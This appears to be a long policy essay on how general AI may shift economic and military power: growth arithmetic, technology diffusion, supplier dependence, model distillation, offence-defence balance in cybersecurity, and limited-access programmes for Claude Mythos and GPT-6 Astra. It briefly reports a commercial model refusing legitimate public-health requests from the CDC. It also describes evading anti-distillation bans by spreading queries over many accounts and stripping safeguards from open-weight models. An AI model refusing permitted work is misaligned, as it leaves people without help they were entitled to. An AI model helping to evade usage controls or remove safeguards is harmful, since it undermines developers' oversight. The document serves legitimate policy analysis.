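If two economies start at the same size and the leader's grows 10% a year while the follower's grows 3%, the leader's is about 1.93 times as large after ten years, or (1.10/1.03)^10. If both governments spend 3% of output on defence, the leader's budget is also 1.93 times as large. The follower can match it by spending 5.8% of output, which would hurt but is possible. The United States spent more than that for most of the 1950s and 1960s. Armies also fight with equipment bought over many years, and the leader's total spending over the decade is only about 1.5 times the follower's.

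A temporary lead in adopting AI leaves a lasting gap, but the gap stops widening in relative terms once the follower grows as fast as the leader. If the leader grows at 20% a year and the follower grows at 3% for two years before matching it, the ratio reaches (1.20/1.03)^2, or about 1.36, and stays there. The leader's relative lead keeps growing only if something, such as a shortage of chips or bad policy, keeps the follower's growth slower.

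It is unclear whether growth of 10% or 20% a year is realistic. China averaged nearly 10% for three decades after 1980, but it was catching up and could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere. No large country at the technological frontier has grown that fast for so long.

The US federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls, and much less from company profits. If AGI weakens workers' bargaining power and shifts income from wages to profits, tax revenue could grow more slowly than the economy unless Congress changes the law. For a country that buys its AI from abroad, much of the profit would also be earned in other countries, where it is harder to tax.

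### Wide adoption or first invention

These calculations don't explain why one country would grow faster than another. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) reviews *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the decisive step is spreading a general-purpose technology across many sectors. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and makes other inventions more valuable. Electricity is the usual example. Ding rejects the traditional view, known as leading-sector theory, that a country rises by inventing first and dominating the newest industries.

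Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because its many mechanics and engineers spread machinery across industries, helped by institutes that held evening lectures. In the second, Germany had the best chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and became the leading economy. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further and faster through American businesses, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding thinks the winner in each case was the country best at training large numbers of ordinary engineers, and that a few brilliant scientists were not enough.

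Ding thinks the United States' advantage in AI lies in the software engineers and AI specialists spread through its economy, and that officials worry too much about inventions leaking to China. He considers it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students who would add to the supply of engineers. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* summarises his view that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. By contrast, the experts consulted by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) for *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* doubted that China would make the breakthroughs but thought it might integrate existing AI into its work and weapons better than the United States.

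*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. David Kang argues that Japan was always too small to catch up with the United States, whatever it did with computers. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so its economy would be as large with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that Japan came close, with GDP reaching 71% of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now around 65%. He also thinks total output is the wrong measure, because a state with a large population has to spend more on welfare and internal security. He prefers an index by Michael Beckley that combines GDP with GDP per person.

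The choice of index makes a large difference. Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per capita, so if two countries have equal populations, their power ratio is the square of their GDP ratio. The leader that is 1.93 times as rich becomes 3.7 times as powerful, and the one that is 1.36 times as rich becomes 1.8 times as powerful. But the same index gives China only about a tenth of American power (0.65 × 0.65/4 ≈ 0.11), which seems too low as a measure of its navy.

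Daniel Drezner finds the theory persuasive about the past but hard to use, because general-purpose technologies are difficult to recognise early and their benefits can take decades. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many kinds of patent mention a technology. Early recognition is less of a problem for AI than for most technologies, since AI already has an unusually wide range of uses. Victor Seow, a historian, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. His question matters because adoption in the 2026 surveys could be 22%, 37% or 40%, depending on the question and the firms surveyed.

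Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI, unlike earlier technologies, might replace workers so quickly that it drives its own spread. If so, Ding's mechanism would change, because general AI could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records or teach the staff to use it. A country short of engineers could then rent AI to do their work, and computing power would matter more than technical colleges. Ding's three cases cannot settle this, but they are better evidence that invention alone is not enough, which agrees with Mitre's argument about armies.

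### How fast adoption can go

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect the main effects of AI to take decades. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people use it, and that many of the obstacles to using it, such as a hospital's liability insurance, lie outside the technology. Although they call AI "normal", they consider it important and compare it to electricity. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around the motors.

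In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as language models; companies turn it into products, such as AI code editors; early users try them; and organisations then adapt their work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so capabilities can advance quickly while organisations barely change. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the people involved know the drawbacks of the delay.

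They argue that much of the apparent speed of AI adoption reflects only access to the technology. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

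Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide office work into three steps, which are deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up the second step. If that step takes 60% of a team's time and AI reduces it to nothing, the team can do at most two and a half times as much work. Further gains would require AI to make decisions and take responsibility for the results, and the law may not be ready for that. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the company using it, and that human reviewers may not keep up (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

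Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expects faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and regards AI that improves itself as the central issue. They answer that self-improvement wouldn't remove obstacles outside the technology, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but argues that even a slow transformation can be different in kind from those caused by earlier inventions. This is a fair criticism of the word "normal", but it mostly doesn't challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable.

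Aschenbrenner expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that firms can hire much as they hire people. Factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor, but an office that already employs remote staff would have to change little. This seems right for work that happens entirely on a computer and has results someone can check easily. The argument is weaker for surgeons, judges and regulators, because the constraint on their work is often a rule about who may decide.

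The 2026 revenue figures also count partly against the slow view. Anthropic mostly charges by the amount customers use, so its revenue measures use and not just access. Companies would not keep paying for billions of requests just out of curiosity. But high use doesn't show that firms have reorganised, and the share reporting an effect on earnings hasn't changed, which suggests that most have not. If the slow view is right, AI might add about one percentage point to growth, and the leader would be only 10% larger than the follower after ten years. The leader would need about 30 years to build the gap that a two-year head start on 20% growth creates.

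### Dependence on a few suppliers

A seller can gain power over its customers long before its economy outgrows theirs. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman explained how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. These countries sold much of their produce to Germany, while Germany bought only a small share of its imports from any one of them. Breaking off trade would have hurt them far more than it would have hurt Germany.

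AI could create the same imbalance. Suppose 10% of a country's output depends on one foreign model, and its firms would need three months to switch to another. A sudden cut-off would lose the country about 2.5% of a year's output. If the country provides 1% of the supplier's revenue, the supplier would lose far less. The country's loss depends equally on the share of output that relies on the model and the time it takes to switch, so a country that could switch in a week would lose much less. Switching is fairly easy for a translator and much harder for a tax office that has built its procedures around one company's agents.

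AI companies have suppliers of their own. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $500 billion on computing with six partners over a decade, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. At least $110 billion will go to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and Anthropic must pay much of the total whether or not it uses the computers. Amazon and Google are also among its largest shareholders, and Google sells a competing model. Shareholders have little direct control, because Anthropic's seven founders jointly direct 50.1% of the votes on major decisions, but owning the data centres Anthropic uses gives a company more immediate power over it than voting does.

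The data centres depend on an even narrower supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Since 2022, the United States has used this concentration to restrict China's access to the best chips. Control of chips matters even when the models are free, because a country with a fifth as many chips as another can run only a fifth as many copies of the same model and gets about a fifth as much work from them.

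A supplier's power to cut off customers weakens with use, because other customers see it happen and start looking for alternatives. American export controls on chips have given China a strong reason to develop its own. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations. Their cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad but still worked in Russia, because the government had built a domestic payment network after earlier sanctions.

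### Imitation by rivals

Selling a model also helps rivals copy it. The simplest method, distillation, requires only an ordinary account, not access to the model's weights. The rival sends a large set of questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to answer in the same way. If the teacher's outputs include its reasoning, the rival can train the student on that too.

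Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can cost very little. If a rival collects a million answers, each 5,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), at $20 per million tokens, it pays $100,000. Training a leading model from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, according to *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026). The rival still has to pay to train its own model on the answers, so it saves less than these figures suggest. The seller can forbid distillation in its terms and close suspicious accounts, but a determined rival can spread its questions over thousands of ordinary-looking accounts.

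Elbaum thinks distillation is a major reason Chinese models have almost caught up. He cites Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, which found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard had narrowed from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. This is weak evidence for his explanation, because Chinese developers also do original research and Elbaum does not separate its effect from that of copying. The leaderboard may also understate the gap, since its scores come from people choosing between two answers, and on everyday questions both may be good. Models with similar scores could still differ greatly in their ability to break into a well-defended network.

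The gap is wider on other measures. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late September 2026. SiliconANGLE reported at the time that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had scored 46.3 according to Xiaomi. The next two open models were Chinese too, so how far open-weight models lag is a rough guide to the gap between published American and Chinese models. Haigh's estimate of four to six months and AISI's earlier finding of six to ten months therefore seem more informative than the 2.7% figure.

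Developers can slow imitation by selling less. A company that keeps its best model for its own use gives rivals no outputs to copy, but gives up revenue that would pay for the next model. Some developers compromise by releasing a model first to selected defenders. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison officers in AI companies and get exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before public release. This would count as military use if the category depends on who gets access first.

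Distillation does more to break a monopoly than to make two countries equally powerful. A student model can approach its teacher's abilities, but its owner needs original research to get ahead. Copying a model also does not provide the chips to run millions of copies or the customers to pay for them.

### Middle powers as customers and dependants

Middle powers, as used here, are countries with substantial economies but no world-leading AI developer, such as Canada, Brazil and most of Europe. They can gain a great deal as customers. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, an amount few of these governments could justify spending on a national project that might fail. Buying AI is much cheaper. If a country spends 2% of its output on foreign AI and its output rises by 8%, it is still 6% better off. Ding's history is encouraging for them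 because it suggests that a country that adopts a technology well can do better than the one that invented it.

Countries that buy general AI can lose independence. CFG warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners, and that this threatens the European Union in particular. A supplier or its government could ask a buyer for a favourable vote on trade rules or for support against China. It would rarely need to threaten openly to cut off access, since both sides would know how much harm that would do.

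A country can protect itself well against an ordinary business failure by buying from several companies. If each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25%. But if the two are American, a single order from Washington can stop both. Adding a Chinese supplier reduces that risk but makes the country depend on Beijing as well, and the United States might object.

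Open weights offer more independence. In CFG's Plateau scenario, European governments are reluctant to restrict open models because they can use them in public services without sending sensitive data abroad. A government can also keep an open model running on its own computers and switch to it in an emergency. Using a model six months behind the best would make little difference to a tax office, but it might put a national cybersecurity agency at a disadvantage if attackers had the newer one.

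Some middle powers also have something the leaders need. The Netherlands and Taiwan could disrupt the production of advanced chips, which gives them more influence than the size of their economies would suggest. But they can't use that influence freely. Since 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and Taiwan relies on the United States for much of its defence.

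## Defensive use: whether protection can keep ahead of attack

Some protection built with general AI, such as a large missile shield, also makes it safer for its owner to attack. Other kinds of protection threaten nobody, but they have to keep up with attackers who can use the same AI. Evidence from 2026 suggests that finding weaknesses in software is now much easier than repairing them.

### Protection that threatens nobody

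A protective measure can make a rival less safe if it blocks an attack that the rival relies on to deter others. China's safety depends partly on being able to hit American cities after an American attack, so a shield that stopped its missiles would make China less safe. No country's safety depends on being able to give Americans smallpox or break into their hospitals' computers, so vaccines and software patches don't weaken nuclear deterrence.

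A hardened power grid is slightly harder to classify as purely defensive. Suppose two countries could each black out the other, and each holds back for fear of reprisal. If one hardens its grid, it can attack with less to fear. But this matters much less than a missile shield, because a nuclear-armed country doesn't depend on the threat of blackouts for its survival. The other country can also respond by hardening its own grid, which leaves both safer.

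How a defence affects rivals also depends on whether it is shared. Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, is open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse its code. When the people who maintain it publish a patch for a flaw, Chinese and American servers can both install it. An intelligence agency that was secretly using the flaw can then no longer use it on any patched server, including its enemies' servers. A state that secretly vaccinated its soldiers against a disease for which nobody else had a vaccine would look as if it planned to spread that disease. Publishing the recipe would remove most of the suspicion. A missile shield is harder to share, because a rival that knows exactly how it works may also learn how to get past it.

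### The offence-defence balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma's danger depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell them apart. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis measured this partly by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. He also asked whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

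| | Outsiders cannot tell defence from attack | Outsiders can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | The most dangerous case. Even peaceful states prepare to attack | Aggression may succeed, but a state preparing for it gives itself away |
| Defence has the advantage | States alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe at once | The safest case. Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

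Jervis knew that weapons don't fit neatly into such a table. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, although they look defensive because they can't be used until enemy planes arrive. Egypt could hardly have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, since they protected its troops from the Israeli air force. Leaders can also misjudge the balance between attack and defense. In 1914 most European generals expected a quick victory for whoever attacked, but trenches and machine guns then held their armies back for years.

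The balance can also shift when both sides increase their investment equally. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argue that such increases often help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. In a land war, two tiny armies can't do each other much harm. As both grow, the attacker can concentrate its troops and break through where the border is thinly guarded. Once both are very large, the defender can guard the whole border.

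The search for software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers and defenders search independently, each side has a chance p of finding any given flaw, and defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers then end up with 1,000 × p × (1 − p) flaws they can use, which is 90 when p is 10%, 250 when p is 50%, 90 when p is 90%, and about 10 when p is 99%. Better tools therefore favour attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and defenders after that.

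This is encouraging, because AI is rapidly raising p. But the calculation assumes that the stock of flaws is fixed, whereas programmers and AI systems write new code every day. Checking new code before release would help. The calculation also assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, which is much further from the truth.

### Plans for putting defence first

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. This approach became known as differential technology development. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, extends the idea and describes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies, such as training that makes a model refuse to help burglars, make a risky technology less dangerous. Defensive technologies,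 such as software patches, limit the harm without changing the risky technology. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. For example, programmers can rewrite old software in a language that rules out many common errors.

The order of invention matters because protection, like a vaccine, is much more useful if it arrives before the threat. But choosing what to develop first requires predicting how people will use each technology, which is difficult for tools such as vulnerability finders that help both attackers and defenders. Slowing dangerous work also requires rivals to cooperate. Protective work can be sped up without their cooperation, but often no customer will pay for it. For example, a company that spends $1 million securing open-source code and gets 5% of a $10 million benefit loses $500,000, while everybody else gains $9.5 million.

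In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put more weight on speeding up protection. He called his programme defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and applied it to physical resilience, biology, computer security and the quality of public information. His argument is partly political. People may accept a powerful ruler for protection when attack is easy, but they have less need of one when they can easily defend themselves, as the Swiss could in their mountains. Buterin therefore prefers protection that people can run themselves to a single guardian with the best AI.

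Even if every household and town followed Buterin's advice, a skilled attacker with superintelligence might still overwhelm them. Because of this risk, he suggested in a follow-up essay in 2025 that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give society time to prepare. This would require considerable central authority, which is in tension with the decentralised approach he otherwise favours.

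In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects AI to let countries design and build complex systems very quickly and in huge numbers. He thinks it is unrealistic to ask rival governments to stop competing now, but he wants them to have plans ready for when neither side can be confident of winning. They would then deploy defensive systems together and verify each other's compliance, using methods that reveal agreed facts while protecting other secrets.

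Drexler thinks the question of whether a technology favours defence is misleading, because it assumes that countries will build attacking and defending systems on a similar scale. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If two rivals agree to keep only 100 missiles each, and each builds 2,000 interceptors for $20 billion, either can fire 20 interceptors at every missile, so defence wins even though an interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile.

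The plan works only if neither side can secretly build thousands more missiles, so it depends more on verification than on interceptors. The two sides would also have to build their shields at a similar pace, since whoever finished first would be freer to attack until the other caught up. Drexler replies that AI could help design verification systems and find agreements too detailed for people to work out on their own. He also wants experts from rival countries to start talking early. This seems wise, because the players in RAND's crisis exercises found they needed Beijing's help just when they had prepared to confront it.

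### Biology and the advantage of the attacker

Critics object that some fields favour attackers no matter how much both sides invest, and biology is the usual example. A contagious disease spreads without further effort from whoever released it, while defenders may have to protect billions of people. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed. General AI might supply some of the expertise such a group lacks.

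The COVID-19 pandemic shows why defence is slow. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. American regulators did not authorise it until December, because Moderna first had to test it on tens of thousands of people and arrange to manufacture it, so designing it faster would have saved almost no time.

CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to cut the time from identifying a new threat to having a vaccine ready to 100 days. Even that may be too long. If cases double every week, 100 cases become about two million in 100 days (100 × 2^(100/7)). If other measures slow the doubling time to two weeks, the total is about 14,000. A vaccine is therefore much more valuable if those measures have already slowed the disease.

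Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommends several defences against pandemics in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). Laboratories can check sewage for any genetic sequence that is rapidly becoming more common, without knowing in advance which one to look for. Comfortable, reliable masks can protect essential workers. Certain ultraviolet lamps can kill germs in the air of an occupied room, although researchers are still studying their long-term safety. If each patient would normally infect three others, and masks and cleaner air each halve the number of infections, each patient infects only 0.75 others on average (3 × 0.5 × 0.5) and the outbreak shrinks. These measures don't threaten rivals, and most would also help against ordinary flu.

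Defenders can also restrict access to physical materials more easily than to software. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer. An attacker can get around these checks by finding a less careful supplier, but may get caught while looking for one.

These replies show that attackers don't have to keep their advantage forever. They are less reassuring about the next few years, because someone has to pay for the masks, install the lamps and persuade every supplier to check its orders. A new AI model can spread much faster than lamps can be installed. Defenders therefore need early access to the best biological tools and enough time to build what those tools help them design.

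### Who received Mythos and Astra first

Differential access means giving defenders a powerful tool before others get it. It tests the case for defence better than general arguments about whether AI favours attackers, because we can examine what defenders found with the tool and how much they repaired before others caught up. Two AI companies have tried this with software security.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, while its own researchers searched open-source projects for flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers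 of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

The programme's restriction was still in place in November, but that alone did not mean defenders still had a head start. Anthropic expected in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was quicker, and its GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks only a month after Mythos did. This did not necessarily end defenders' head start over criminals, because OpenAI had its own safeguards. The head start ends when criminals can run a comparable model without safeguards or get around the safeguards on someone else's.

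OpenAI gave more people access from the beginning. In April it opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests, to thousands of verified defenders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. It later split its Daybreak programme into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security research. Applicants must prove their identity and accept monitoring.

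In a test described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% of advanced security requests, compared with 2% with Blue access and 95% for the special model available through Red. Blue members can still use their model to review code and check patches, but for the most advanced work they get little more than the public does.

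OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it rated Astra "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that only a small group of testers could at first use the model for advanced security work. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, although OpenAI declined to name the companies, according to Fortune (2026). Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the public with stronger protections against misuse.

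OpenAI set no fixed period for the testers' privileged access. It planned to admit more defenders through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model was helping them without creating too much risk. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to some Red customers. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the early users, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

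Some defenders think the tools they are given are too limited. Max Justicz, an engineer who used Daybreak Blue to find a serious flaw in widely used server software, complained that OpenAI had since made Blue less useful for finding flaws. He had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence, a check that seems unlikely to stop a criminal. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, adds that attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI accepts that its limits on Astra will block some legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

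Access also affects the balance of power between countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Ukraine, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access. Everyone benefits when these defenders help fix open-source software, but countries outside the programme gain nothing when the defenders fix their own private systems. A government can also pass a defensive tool to its intelligence agencies, so its early access may worry rivals.

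### What they found and what share was fixed

By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and several were finding them over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Anthropic hasn't published how many flaws its partners have fixed in total, partly because describing a flaw before users install the patch would help attackers.

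Public information about open-source software is better. In the table, candidates are suspected flaws the AI found, and fixed flaws are those for which maintainers released a patch.

| Search | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share of reported flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, 22 May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Glasswing, 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
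| GPT-6 Cyber on Linux, ten days after reporting | 2,308 | 304 | 61 | 20% |

The November figures for Glasswing come from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the May count of reports and fixes to a security mailing list. The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled in five months, but only 1.7% of the November candidates had led to a patch, and most had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws straight to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. For the rest, outside security firms first reproduced each flaw and wrote a report, and Anthropic calls this human review the bottleneck. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write patches.

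OpenAI's agents searched for flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux computer take full control of it. They suspected 2,308 flaws and eventually identified 948 separate ones that an attacker could exploit, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent the 304 most critical to the maintainers with proposed patches. After ten days the maintainers had fixed 61 and prepared patches for 43 more, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploitable flaw. These are the company's own results, and outsiders have checked few of them.

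VulnCheck, a security company, is much more critical of Glasswing. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual flaws, and only 15 new ones between early September and November. Anthropic's dashboard shows more fixes and faster progress, from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. At that rate of about 100 a month, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the flaws Anthropic has already reported.

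The number of fixes may also exaggerate the danger, because some reports are wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in this dispute, but the lower ratings came from maintainers, who know their own software well.

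VulnCheck also reports that attackers have used only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. The others could still have been dangerous if left unfixed. Maintainers often fix a flaw before anyone publishes its details, and the programme is meant to prevent attacks.

### What a head start is worth

How quickly defenders fix flaws largely determines how much they gain from getting an AI tool before attackers do. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 flaws. Defenders use an AI to find 900 of them and fix 540 before attackers get the same tool. That leaves 460 flaws, including 360 that defenders found but did not fix. If attackers then find 90% of the remaining flaws, they will have 414 to exploit. They would have had 900 without the defenders' head start, which is more than twice as many.

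Attackers find N × p × (1 − p × f) flaws, where N is the original number, p is the share the tool finds and f is the share of those that defenders fix. The table applies this formula to 1,000 flaws.

| Share the tool finds | Share of those fixed | Flaws left | Flaws attackers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 1,000 | 900 |
| 90% | 12% | 892 | 803 |
| 90% | 60% | 460 | 414 |
| 99% | 60% | 406 | 402 |
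| 90% | 90% | 190 | 171 |

Improving the tool so that it finds 99% of flaws instead of 90% barely helps, because attackers later get the better tool too. Fixing 90% of the flaws found, up from 60%, cuts the number available to attackers from 414 to 171. If defenders fix less than half of what they find, a better tool leaves them worse off. With 12% fixed, the same improvement in the tool increases the attackers' total from 803 to 872. Garfinkel and Dafoe's shift towards defence therefore does not happen unless defenders can fix more than half the flaws they find.

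The 12% is the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had fixed by November. It is only a rough guide to the whole head start, since companies fix their own code faster and maintainers try to fix the most dangerous flaws first. The calculation also assumes that the attackers' tool searches independently. If it found the same 900 flaws as the defenders' tool, the attackers would get the 360 unfixed ones instead of 414, and the repair rate would matter even more.

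A longer head start helps only if defenders use the time. If they fix 15% of the remaining known flaws each month, they fix 62% in six months and 86% in a year. At 2% a month, they fix 11% in six months and 22% in a year, far less than the faster rate achieves in six months.

Users also have to install the patches. If 30% of computers still lack each of the 540 patches, a typical computer has another 162 open flaws, which attackers can locate by studying the patches. This raises the number of flaws available to attackers from 414 to 576.

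### Whether repair can speed up

Organisations that control their own code can fix flaws quickly. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for checking code and suggesting fixes, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws. By about the same time, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws that Glasswing had reported. Anthropic says much of the difference arose because companies were fixing their own software, while open-source projects often rely on volunteers who must coordinate with outsiders.

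AI can take over more of this work. OpenAI's Defense Factory traces a flaw through a program and proposes a patch, and another tool, Red Team, can test whether the patch blocks the attack. Engineers still review each patch before using it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Skipping that review would be risky because a bad patch can break the software or introduce a new flaw.

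Linux shows some signs of progress. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, though he added that this "sounds lovely if true". But ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* also cites Google figures showing that the number of flaws published each month had more than doubled since January, and that the number attackers were using had grown similarly. Linux, which has experienced maintainers, may be catching up while software as a whole falls behind.

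From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, down from 90, because it thinks another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will send a patch or a temporary workaround where it can, and negotiate separate timetables for critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline makes sense if it leads to faster repairs, but if a volunteer can't finish in time, publication gives attackers the details of an open flaw.

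Money will help somewhat. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to pay for access by government agencies and essential services with limited budgets. But a water company that can stop its pumps for maintenance only twice a year can't install patches every week, even if AI writes them cheaply. It gains more from measures that protect it against flaws nobody has found yet, such as separating the pumps from its office network, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping records that reveal an intruder. Most of these measures existed long before general AI, and the company can start on them before it has access to Mythos or Astra.

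## When one use turns into another, and whether rules can keep them apart

A model that finds flaws in a water company's software can also find them in the software of an enemy's power station. Whoever controls the model can turn it from defence to attack just by giving a different customer access, changing its instructions or removing some of its safeguards. Companies and governments have tried several kinds of rule to prevent this. The best documented is a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which broke down in 2026.

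### How a use changes

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of its requests. Safeguards that stop a terrorist planning an epidemic can also hinder a scientist tracking one, because the two may ask similar questions. Anthropic worked with the government to make the model suitable for the agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

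That change served a defensive purpose, but similar changes can help an attacker. OpenAI's special model for approved researchers, for example, carries out many security requests that its ordinary models refuse. A change of instructions can be even smaller. The bank and the intelligence agency that bought the same vulnerability finder could give it almost identical instructions, except that the agency would add that nobody must notice. That addition might not reveal the agency's purpose to the seller, because banks also test whether their security staff notice intruders.

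Military technology can become civilian in much the same way. The American armed forces built the satellite navigation system GPS, and for years they deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than their own. Users learned to correct the errors with a receiver at a known location. The separation failed partly because another part of the government, the US Coast Guard, wanted greater accuracy and broadcast such corrections to ships. The government stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000.

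### Anthropic's two limits

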